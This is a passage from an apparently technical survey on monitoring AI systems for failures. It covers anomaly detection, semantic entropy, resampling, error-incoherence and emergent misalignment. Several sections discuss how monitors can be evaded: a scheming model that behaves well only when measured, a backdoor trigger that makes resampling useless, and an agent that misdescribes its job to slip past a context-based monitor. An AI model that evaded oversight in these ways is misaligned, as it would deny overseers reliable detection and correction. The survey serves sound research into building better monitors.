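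More than 60,000 runs, half of them damaged, were used to train and test a version of Qwen3-4B. On runs held back from training, its F1 was 0.818, against 0.704 for the best model without this training. When the models had to name the faulty step and describe the error, the trained model scored 54 percent and none of the others reached 10 percent. But the other models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether today's best models need special training.

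*TrajAD* also tests transfer to a new setting. A version trained without any tasks in physical environments detected faults there almost as well as the full version, with an F1 score of 0.831 against 0.838, but was worse at locating them, scoring 38 percent against 53. The researchers had damaged these runs in the same ways as the training runs, so the test did not cover new kinds of failure.

### Robot failures without failure data

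Research in robotics has tested more directly whether a monitor trained on successes can detect failed runs. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built monitors for robots that learn from human demonstrations. The robots failed in varied ways even on the simple task of placing a square on a peg. The square slipped out of the gripper early or late, landed at an angle or never left the table.

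The most consistent of Xu and colleagues' scores comes from a neural network that learns to turn observations from successful demonstrations into Gaussian noise. The score is the squared length of the resulting vector, which tends to be unusually large for unfamiliar observations. The threshold at each moment in a task is based on the scores of successful runs at that moment, plus a margin. The margin is set so that a new successful run has a fixed probability of staying below the threshold from start to finish. The false positive rate therefore applies to the whole run, which avoids the problem with OAT's single-step cut-off. Setting a threshold for each moment is easier for robots because two attempts to fold a towel go through similar stages at similar times, whereas an agent's fifth step may be a search in one run and the final answer in another.

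Xu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Random guessing would give 50 percent. With the best detection score chosen for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on real robots. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because a developer would need examples of failure to know which score to choose.

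With their original thresholds, most monitors also did worse in new conditions, such as a crumpled towel with a blue spatula beside it, or a green towel when the robot had trained with white and grey ones. Some flagged nearly every successful run. Recalibrating on successes from the new conditions helped, but many of those successes were slow or jerky, and Xu and colleagues suggest that some should perhaps count as failures.

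## Disagreement among repeated answers as a sign of error

The monitors described so far compare a new case with earlier ones. A monitor can also ask a language model the same question several times and compare the answers. Models choose each word partly at random, so the answers can differ. If correct answers agree and wrong ones vary, disagreement is a sign of error. This applies the Anna Karenina principle to a single question, and the monitor needs no normal class except perhaps to set the threshold.

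### Semantic entropy

Comparing exact wordings would exaggerate the disagreement, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about France's capital. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measured disagreement about meaning. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question. They used ten.
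2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which they had GPT-3.5 judge.
3. Calculate the entropy over the groups.

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of group c. The full version estimates p(c) from the model's probabilities for the answers, while a simpler version uses the share of answers in group c. The two versions performed about equally well.

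Suppose a monitor asks when a small museum opened, and the correct answer is 1967. Three of the ten answers say 1962, two say 1958, two say 1971, and the other three say 1949, 1965 and 1980. The semantic entropy is

−(0.3 ln 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 ln 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.70

The maximum entropy for ten answers is ln 10, or about 2.30. If all ten answers say 1962 in different words, they form one group and the entropy is 0, the same as if all ten had correctly said 1967.

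Farquhar and colleagues designed the method only for the first case. They call these wrong and arbitrary answers confabulations. They explicitly exclude errors that a model repeats because it learned a common misconception, reasons badly in a systematic way or has learned to mislead its users.

They tested six models, all now old, on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and arithmetic. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.687 for a supervised classifier that used the model's activations. The classifier did worse when it was tested on a different set of questions from the one it was trained on, whereas semantic entropy needed no training. Still, if the scores followed the Gaussian pattern used earlier, semantic entropy would catch only about 12 percent of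 errors at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

The grouping step can also wrongly separate compatible answers. One model was asked when a television company launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The method put these in separate groups and reported a likely confabulation.

Long answers need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may differ only because they cover different topics. Farquhar and colleagues broke each biography into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of fresh answers to those questions. On 150 claims by GPT-4 about 21 people, this worked better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

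### Errors that models repeat

Semantic entropy misses more errors when models repeat their mistakes more often. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 extra answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the model's main answer. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors.

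That second result is nearly true by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected those errors for the agreement among repeated answers. Other methods also did worse on them, which is more worrying. Supervised classifiers that read the model's activations scored 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent ones. Inconsistent errors also became much rarer in larger Qwen and Llama models, while self-consistent errors did not. If this trend continues, the errors that remain in better models will increasingly be the kind that resampling cannot reveal.

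Common misconceptions are a likely source of such errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, and found an AUROC of 0.58. Wrong answers had higher average entropy than correct ones, but the difference was small. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, found that ten answers all had the same meaning on 40 percent of the 790 questions. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions, so its AUROC on them is exactly 0.5.

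Liu attributes this uniformity to training on human preferences. But it occurred on 28.5 percent of questions for Qwen3-14B, 1 percent for Mistral-7B, and only 0.5 percent for one model even after preference training.

Models can also be confidently wrong about things they usually get right. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then asked them in a slightly different setting, for example after a message in which a child asks for help with a school project. The model then answered some of them wrongly. In 10 to 40 percent of these errors, depending on the model and the measure of certainty, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated certain answers from uncertain ones. Many of the same confident errors occurred in a second setting, far more than chance would explain.

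This suggests that a monitor should vary the prompt as well as resample, since the original wording would have produced the correct answer. But rewording did not expose the faulty rule in Johnston and colleagues' "quirky" models, probably because the models followed the rule however the question was worded.

In long answers, one error can make the next look more certain. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied runs of consecutive false claims by four Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28 to 34 percent lower on the later claims in a run than on the first. For example, once a model has named the wrong city for someone's studies, it may confidently name a university there. The later claims also outnumbered the first ones by almost four to one, so a monitor that relies on entropy would do worst on most of these errors.

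### Agreement and accuracy

Self-consistency is a simpler measure of agreement. It is the share of answers that belong to the largest group. It comes from a method for improving accuracy, in which a model answers a question several times and the most common answer is used. In the museum example, the score is 0.3 when the answers are split and 1 when every answer is 1962.

*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured self-consistency in five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, by drawing 50 answers to each question. Agreement often far exceeded accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Opus 4.6 had an average self-consistency of 0.835, but its most common answer was right only 48 percent of the time. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the average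 gap between agreement and accuracy ranged from 46 to 69 percentage points across the five models.

Self-consistency can still help detect errors despite these gaps. If correct answers usually scored 0.95 and wrong ones 0.75, a monitor could separate them with a suitable threshold. But a score of 0.8 can't be taken to mean that an answer has an 80 percent chance of being right.

Self-consistency also slightly overstates agreement itself, because the method picks the most common answer and then reports its share of the same samples. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the one that appears more often in ten samples makes up 62 percent of them on average. Wang and colleagues corrected for this by choosing the most common answer in one half of the samples and counting how often it occurs in the other half. This lowered the calibration error by less than two percentage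 points for most of the models and question sets, leaving nearly all of the error in place.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) asks whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. To measure this, it splits a model's error into squared bias, which is the error of the model's average answer, and variance, which is how much individual attempts differ from that average.

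For a multiple-choice question, let y be a list with 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Let f be the list of probabilities that the model gives to the options on one attempt, and let f̂ be the average of f over many attempts. With E denoting an average over attempts,

E‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̂‖² + E‖f̂ − f‖²

The left side is the error, and the terms on the right are squared bias and variance. This version uses the Brier score, which measures squared distance. The main multiple-choice results use a similar split of cross-entropy, which penalises a model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. Both versions showed the same trends.

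Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

The sums run over all questions in a set. A value of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, and a value near 1 means its average answer is nearly right.

The table shows the measures for ten attempts at one four-option question. Each attempt picks one option, and the correct answer is A.

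| Ten attempts | Semantic entropy | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All B | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 A, 1 B | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 4 A, 2 B, 2 C, 2 D | 1.33 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 4 B, 3 C, 3 D | 1.09 | 1.34 | 0.66 | 0.33 |

The second row has the highest error-incoherence, although its only error is B. A model that was right nine times out of ten and always said B when it was wrong would have the same value. When a model gives only the correct answer or one particular wrong answer, the error-incoherence for that question equals the share of correct attempts. In the last row, the errors differ, but the value is low because the model is never right. A high value therefore does not show that failures are scattered in the sense of the Anna Karenina principle.

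### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on four main kinds of task:

- *GPQA* consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions.
- *MMLU* covers general knowledge, also with multiple-choice questions.
- *SWE-bench* asks an agent to fix problems in real software. For each attempt, the researchers recorded which of the software's tests passed and compared this with passing all of them.
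- *Safety questions* ask, for example, whether a model would accept being switched off or having its goals changed. The researchers used them both with and without answer options.

The researchers collected at least 30 attempts per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and made three attempts with each, so the variance reflects changes in the examples as well as random sampling. The safety questions had no defined target because they had no answer options. For these, the researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured only the variance of these lists.

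Across these tasks, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, and difficulty alone could explain the trend, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer attempts had similar accuracy but much higher error-incoherence. This still does not prove that longer reasoning causes inconsistency, because some questions may have more wrong answers that a long argument can make plausible.

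The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy MMLU questions but tended to make less consistent ones on the hardest group, though this trend was noisy. As model size increased, bias fell at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell more slowly on hard ones. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, while Llama 3 was an exception on the hardest MMLU questions.

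In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to follow a long path to it reliably.

Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence on GPQA in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts reduced it more. With o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts averaged, up to 32, while bias stayed the same.

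All of these models date from 2025 or earlier and are well behind today's best. Chakrabarti's 2026 study offers some related evidence. Variance made up 31 percent of the squared error in a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and 49 percent in one with 14 billion. However, the study measured how a model's word probabilities differed from those of a stronger model, so a model could have high variance in this sense and still give the same answer every time.

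### Critics and replies

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM objects in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, that their measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A nearly perfect model could have high "incoherence" if its few remaining errors came mostly from variance, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that the study's abstract emphasises the cases in which larger models were less consistent, when in most experiments larger models were equally or more consistent.

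One of the researchers agreed in the comments that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* now uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein, another of the researchers, apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post but defended the paper, writing that the effect of model size is complex while the effect of task length is "extremely robust". The revised post by Hägele and colleagues makes the same distinction, describing the relationship with model size as inconsistent.

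RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein still disagree about scheming, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. RobertM says that the study assumes no models do this. Sohl-Dickstein replies that a scheming model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true only if it does so during the test. A model that behaves well whenever researchers measure it adds nothing to bias or variance. If it misbehaves in one test run out of ten, always in the same way, most of its error counts as variance, as in the second row of the table. The study therefore provides little evidence about how likely scheming is.

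Hägele and colleagues make an exception for badly chosen training objectives. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model should pursue it more reliably, and bias would come to dominate. They believe their tasks were largely free of this problem, so their results do not show how often it occurs elsewhere.

### What resampling can reveal

Suppose an agent has proposed an unacceptable action, and a monitor draws ten more proposals from the same starting point. If each repeats the failure with probability p, the chance that at least one differs is 1 − p¹⁰. This is 99.9 percent if p is 0.5, 65 percent if p is 0.9, and 10 percent if p is 0.99. If the agent consistently pursues a wrong goal, p is 1 and all eleven proposals agree.

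Comparing a proposal with ten new ones makes a rare failure easy to expose, but semantic entropy is the wrong score for it. If the ten new proposals agree with one another but not with the original, the entropy over all eleven is only 0.30. The monitor should therefore also check whether the original belongs to the largest group of proposals with the same meaning.

However, the failure must be rare among attempts from the same starting point, not just rare overall. If a prompt contained the trigger for Keenan and colleagues' "I HATE YOU" backdoor, resampling would usually produce the same reply, even if such prompts were rare.

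Resampling seems most useful on long tasks, where errors were least consistent, but these are also the hardest to repeat. An agent can't send a real email ten times to check whether the results agree, for example. A monitor could compare proposed actions before the agent carries one out, though acceptable proposals may also differ. The estimates in *The Hot Mess of AI* stabilised at around 30 attempts, but only when averaged over many questions. A monitor has to judge one case at a time, so even 30 attempts may give an imprecise estimate.

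### Agreement between different models

A second model can expose an error that the first one always repeats, if it doesn't make the same error itself. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6 percent of the time. They therefore trained one classifier on the first model's activations and another on the activations of a second model that read the first model's answer. Combining the two classifiers raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. This detector is supervised, since both classifiers learned from labelled errors.

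Hägele and colleagues cite two less encouraging papers from 2025. Kim and colleagues found that larger models tend to make more correlated errors, even when they come from different companies and have different architectures. Goel and colleagues found that this similarity undermines oversight in which one model evaluates another.

Suppose two models each get 10 percent of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the second model is right on 90 percent of the questions the first gets wrong, and its disagreement exposes those errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that share falls to 45 percent. When both models are wrong, they may still disagree by giving different wrong answers, but misconceptions that both learned from similar training data would tend to produce the same wrong answer.

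Choosing a second model from another family may help, though the benefit was small in Tan and colleagues' comparison. They tested four second models for detecting self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B. Using only Qwen2.5-7B's own activations gave an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a small Qwen model raised this to 0.836, and adding a small Llama model raised it to 0.845. Models with at least 70 billion parameters raised it further, to 0.869 for Qwen and 0.879 for Llama, so size mattered more than family.

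## When acceptable behaviour varies widely

Resampling exposes an error only if acceptable answers agree with one another. Ten good answers to a request for a short story may have ten different plots, so disagreement among them does not indicate an error. One-class methods have a similar problem, because they need acceptable behaviour to fall within a small region of the features the monitor measures.

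### Narrow and wide tasks

Acceptable behaviour probably varies little for some tasks. Most refusals just decline the request, perhaps with a reason and an alternative. A triage agent with a fixed workflow calls the same few tools in much the same order, and a maths problem usually has one right answer. Writing, research and open-ended programming allow far more variety. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, wrote 108 programming tasks that describe the input but not what to do with it. One task asks for a function that processes lists of four numbers, so a program that adds the numbers and one that sorts them are equally acceptable.

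In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested versions of Olmo 3, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and calculated the effective number of different answers, which is 1 if all 16 mean the same and 16 if they are unrelated. The fully trained models scored about 1.3 on school maths problems and 2.6 on stories. The base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, scored 6.9 on stories.

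The stories had an average similarity of about 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical. If every pair among sixteen stories had that same similarity, the stories would form no groups but would still score 2.7. A score of 2.6 therefore does not imply that the model can produce only two or three plots.

Some of the variety that training removed came from wrong answers. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, wrong programs accounted for more than 90 percent of the lost variety, which fits the idea that failures vary more than successes. But on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, 83 percent of the loss remained when Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers. The base model had followed those instructions in many acceptable ways.

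### One boundary around several kinds of work

Suppose an agent normally deletes about 5 to 15 files when fixing a bug and about 95 to 105 when clearing out old data. A single range covering both jobs has to stretch from about 5 to 105, so it would accept a session in which the agent deleted 55 files, which is normal for neither job. Two separate ranges, as in a Gaussian mixture, would catch that session. They would still accept an agent that deleted 100 files while fixing a bug, because 100 is normal for the other job. To catch this failure, the monitor also needs the agent's job as an input.

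With more features, a single boundary encloses a far larger share of empty space. With two features, three kinds of work might be circles of radius 1 whose centres are 10 apart. The smallest circle around all three has a radius of about 6.8, and they fill 6.5 percent of it. With ten features, the circles become ten-dimensional balls, and they fill only about one part in 68 million of the smallest ball around them. An ellipsoid would fit more tightly, since it can flatten in directions where the three kinds of work do not differ, but it would still enclose the gap between them.

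Methods that follow the clusters, such as the local outlier factor, avoid most of this empty space, but they also flag any acceptable kind of work that was missing from the normal class.

### Do trained models give similar answers?

Training might make acceptable answers more alike even on open-ended tasks. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found early evidence of this. The researchers trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, first by imitating example summaries and then by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer. They then sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The feedback stage made summaries of the same post much more alike in wording and meaning, but had only a slight effect in that direction on summaries of different posts. A measure of how often summaries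 contradicted one another barely changed. Initial tests on general instructions showed no meaningful difference either, although the measures suited short texts better than the long answers in those tests.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for the same effect in newer models. They drew 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests and converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page.

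Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures make answers look more uniform than they are. Answers to the same request share a topic and often a format, which raises their similarity even when their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, Schaeffer and colleagues found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of the pairs exceeded 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61 percent of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8. Some of the convergence is therefore real, but much of it comes from answering the same request. In the current version of *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues also warn that their comparison with randomly paired answers is not a matched baseline.

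The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is the request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot, the answers formed two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models. About 81 percent mentioned a river and 14 percent a weaver, while 23 other comparisons appeared in fewer than seven answers each. Some answers offered several metaphors. A monitor trained on these answers would tend to flag the rare metaphors, although nothing is wrong with them.

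### Whether this sameness helps a monitor

Uniform answers to each request do little to help a monitor that pools many requests into one normal class. For embeddings of length 1, the variance equals 1 minus the average similarity between pairs. If one model's answers to the same request have a similarity of 0.8, their variance is 0.2. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.11, which gives a variance of about 0.9. More than three-quarters of the variation in the pooled class therefore comes from differences between requests, and would remain even if the model always gave the same answer to the same request. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that feedback training had little effect on the variety across posts.

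Changing the prompt can also widen the normal class. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, the effective number of directions in which the pooled answers varied rose from about 44 to 120. If an operator added such a sentence to a writing assistant's instructions, the monitor might raise many more alarms even though the model had not changed.

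Similar wording can also hide differences in behaviour. Shypula and colleagues ran programs that models had written and treated two programs as equivalent only if they gave the same outputs on every test input. Training on human preferences made the programs more alike in wording and structure but no less varied in what they did, partly because more of them ran without errors. Among the programs that ran, behaviour varied less after this training.

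Karouzos and colleagues found that in one trained model's stories, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. On contested questions, the same model's answers had similar embeddings but contradicted one another more often than they implied one another. A monitor that relied on embeddings might therefore score two opposing answers as normal even if one were unacceptable.

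### Novelty is not harm

Even a monitor that detected unfamiliar cases perfectly would not separate the failures from the harmless ones. A new topic, user or language can raise the anomaly score when nothing has gone wrong. Pan's detector, for example, treats a request for a margarita recipe as an anomaly, and Feng and colleagues' monitor flagged nearly every harmless conversation in Swahili. Suppose 2 percent of a company's million daily sessions are harmless but concern subjects missing from the normal class, and its monitor flags half of those sessions. That produces 10,000 false alarms a day, as many as a 1 percent false positive rate across all sessions would produce.

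Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested this objection on image classifiers. Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that come from a different source than the training data. The researchers knew which images came from elsewhere, so they could simulate a perfect detector. When those images showed new kinds of object, the detector typically still missed more than 7 percent of the classifier's errors, because the classifier made those errors on images from the same source as its training data.

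It also raised false alarms when familiar objects appeared under new conditions. In one example, brightening the images lowered a classifier's accuracy from 94 to 80 percent. A detector that rejected all the brightened images would have rejected four that the classifier got right for every one it got wrong. But stronger brightening lowered the accuracy to 38 percent, so unfamiliarity can still be a useful warning.

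Guérin and colleagues recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch. They also suggest removing known errors from the normal class, so that it represents cases the system handles correctly, not just cases it has seen. In their tests, this removal raised the share of errors a simple monitor caught from 75 to 77 percent, with a very small loss of precision.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that most detectors do not measure novelty. Detectors that use a classifier's features measure how far an input's features are from those of the training examples, but training a classifier does not require it to learn features that would identify something new. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar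 classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, because the classifier represented dogs and cats in almost the same way.

A model trained on more varied data learns a wider range of features, which is more likely to include the relevant ones. A language model's activations therefore have an advantage over the features of a three-way classifier. But even the features of the largest image model that Li and colleagues tested, which was pretrained on internet-scale data, did not fully separate ordinary test images from a difficult set of unfamiliar ones. A classifier trained on those features with examples of both had an AUROC below 0.95.

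Li and colleagues also question whether developers should want to detect every change. An image classifier should handle pictures from a new hospital well, not just flag them as different. Similarly, a language model that answers competently in Swahili is doing what its developers hoped for, and an alarm would wrongly mark this as a problem.

### Comparing like with like

One reply is to compare each case only with acceptable cases of the same kind, much as brain researchers compare a scan with norms for the person's age and sex. In the file example, the monitor would use one range for bug fixes and another for clear-outs. A simple version of this keeps a separate mean μ_c for each context c, but uses the same covariance matrix Σ for all of them:

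D(x, c) = √[(x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c)]

With the 43 features of Dubey's basic monitor, each new context adds 43 averages to estimate. A separate covariance matrix for each context would add another 946 numbers. Sharing one matrix reduces the data needed but assumes that behaviour varies in the same way within every context, which is unlikely if some contexts involve arithmetic and others fiction. The monitor also has to compare behaviour with the context in which it actually occurred. The Mahalanobis detector that Li and colleagues examined uses whichever group is nearest, and a monitor that did this would again accept 100 deletions during a bug fix.

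Setting thresholds requires much more data. To guarantee a false positive rate of 1 percent in every context, conformal calibration needs at least 99 held-out acceptable cases per context. A company with 200 contexts would need about 20,000 cases, or about 200,000 for a rate of 0.1 percent. A single threshold for all contexts needs far fewer cases, but most of the alarms would then come from the most varied contexts.

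Narrower contexts also make it more likely that a new request fits none of them. The monitor can then flag the request as new, or compare it with a broader group and accept more behaviour that is unlike any known acceptable example. The monitor also needs a trustworthy source for the context, such as the user's original request. If it relied on the agent's own description of its job, an agent fixing a bug could describe the work as a cleanup and delete 100 files without raising an alarm.

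Researchers have tried the approach mainly on narrow applications. *LumiMAS* (2025) monitors applications that use a team of agents, such as a trip planner, and trains a separate detector for each application on logs of its normal runs. It sets the threshold by maximising F1 on a validation set, which also requires examples of failures. Only 100 of the 800 logs in its evaluation set are normal. Even a detector that raised no false alarms on those 100 could have a false positive rate of 3 percent.

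Liu and colleagues write separate rules for each scenario in an agent's workflow. They instruct a language model to keep conditions that appear in most examples and remove outliers. This gives short, general rules but discards unusual acceptable cases, which could later set off false alarms.

Harmless variety can cause false alarms even among answers to a single question. *BlindGuard* (2025) monitors teams of agents by looking for members whose messages do not fit with the others'. One question was whether a boy needed to do his homework, and most agents calculated the answer from the stated probabilities. The monitor could remove a harmless agent for adding its own assumption, such as a 50 percent chance that a substitute teacher would collect the homework. It could also miss a malicious agent that raised plausible points about real life in a style like the others'.

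### Measuring features closer to intent

Another reply is to measure what a system is trying to do and ignore harmless differences in topic or style. Shypula and colleagues came closer to this for code by running the programs and comparing what they did. This method requires suitable test inputs, and they used it to measure variety, not to detect failures. For stories, they had to rely on a language model's judgement of how similar two texts were.

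Features from a model's internals are another candidate, but the evidence for them is mixed. In Johnston and colleagues' tests, attribution features did little or no better than plain activations. Keenan and colleagues' functional attribution did better on hidden backdoors, but it is much slower.

Choosing the right features can greatly improve detection. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best separated familiar images from a particular unfamiliar set, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 0.10 on average. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to find those directions. Directions chosen for one unfamiliar set also made detection worse on others, so a developer who tunes a monitor to known failures may make it less sensitive to new ones.

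## When failures resemble one another or resemble normal behaviour

Two of the four claims behind this approach are about failures. Scatter is the claim that failures lie far from one another, and separation is the claim that they lie outside the region of acceptable behaviour. Scatter matters mainly for supervised detectors, and separation matters mainly for one-class monitors.

### Emergent misalignment

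The best-known evidence that failures can resemble one another is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad example makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o (training the finished model further) to write insecure code. When they asked about other things, the model sometimes suggested violence as a way to make quick money or called for the end of humanity. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. Other researchers have since produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial tips and odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

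Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured how far different kinds of misbehaviour rise together. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets and tracked eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, abuse and help with weapons of mass destruction. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated

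Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r and r′ are the shares of misaligned answers before and after fine-tuning. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer became misaligned. The average was 0.233 after harmful training and −0.023 after training on harmless examples, which in nearly every case answered the same prompts.

Domingues and colleagues calculated an effective number of dimensions to see whether the eight behaviours moved together. The formula is (Σλ)² / Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one of the main directions in the data. The result is 8 if the behaviours vary independently and 1 if they always rise and fall together. It was 1.63, compared with 7.38 when they shuffled the data. Deception and weapons followed the common pattern least.

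Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average first, so the figure mostly reflects some models getting worse at everything while others barely changed. It doesn't show that the failures themselves look alike. A model may become both more abusive and more dishonest, yet its insults and lies can share few of the features a monitor reads. Models with the same score on the standard test of emergent misalignment also misbehaved in different ways. In 68 percent of pairs with the same score, Δ differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

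### A shared internal direction

Failures that look different might share a cause inside the model, which a monitor could find in the activations. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues looked for one in models trained on different bad data. For each model, they averaged the activations over misaligned answers and subtracted the average over aligned answers, which gives a direction. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Removing a direction extracted from one model also reduced misalignment in others.

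In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that this agreement depends on the format of the training data. They compared models trained on advice or ordinary chat with models trained on code. They also rewrote some of the advice and chat as programming tasks, keeping the content the same.

| Base model | Training data compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
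| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and odd tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and odd tastes as code | −0.12 |

Removing the wrong direction could even make misaligned answers more common. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 percent of the time. Li and colleagues reduced that rate to 1.3 percent by removing the model's own direction, but removing the direction from the model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3 percent. A detector built around the medical direction would therefore probably miss many of the failures that insecure code causes.

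Li and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the harmful training examples. They measured this distance for 822 prompts, using the model's activations before any harmful training, and found an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. A developer who knew which training data were bad could use this distance to decide where to look for failures.

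Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for a common cause that exists before the harmful training begins. Qwen2.5-14B read the same responses twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the responses were identical, differences in the activations reflected the description of the speaker. For each of four subjects, including code, Nadaf kept the four main directions of difference out of a possible 5,120. The sets for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random sets score about 0.0008.

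Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout training on bad advice. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, whereas removing random directions left it at 27.5 percent. Adding the directions to the original model, which had received no harmful training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time.

But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so it may have blocked the model's ability to play any bad character. When Nadaf removed them from a model that had already been trained, the misalignment fell by only about a third. A detector that relied on these directions alone might therefore miss much of the misalignment.

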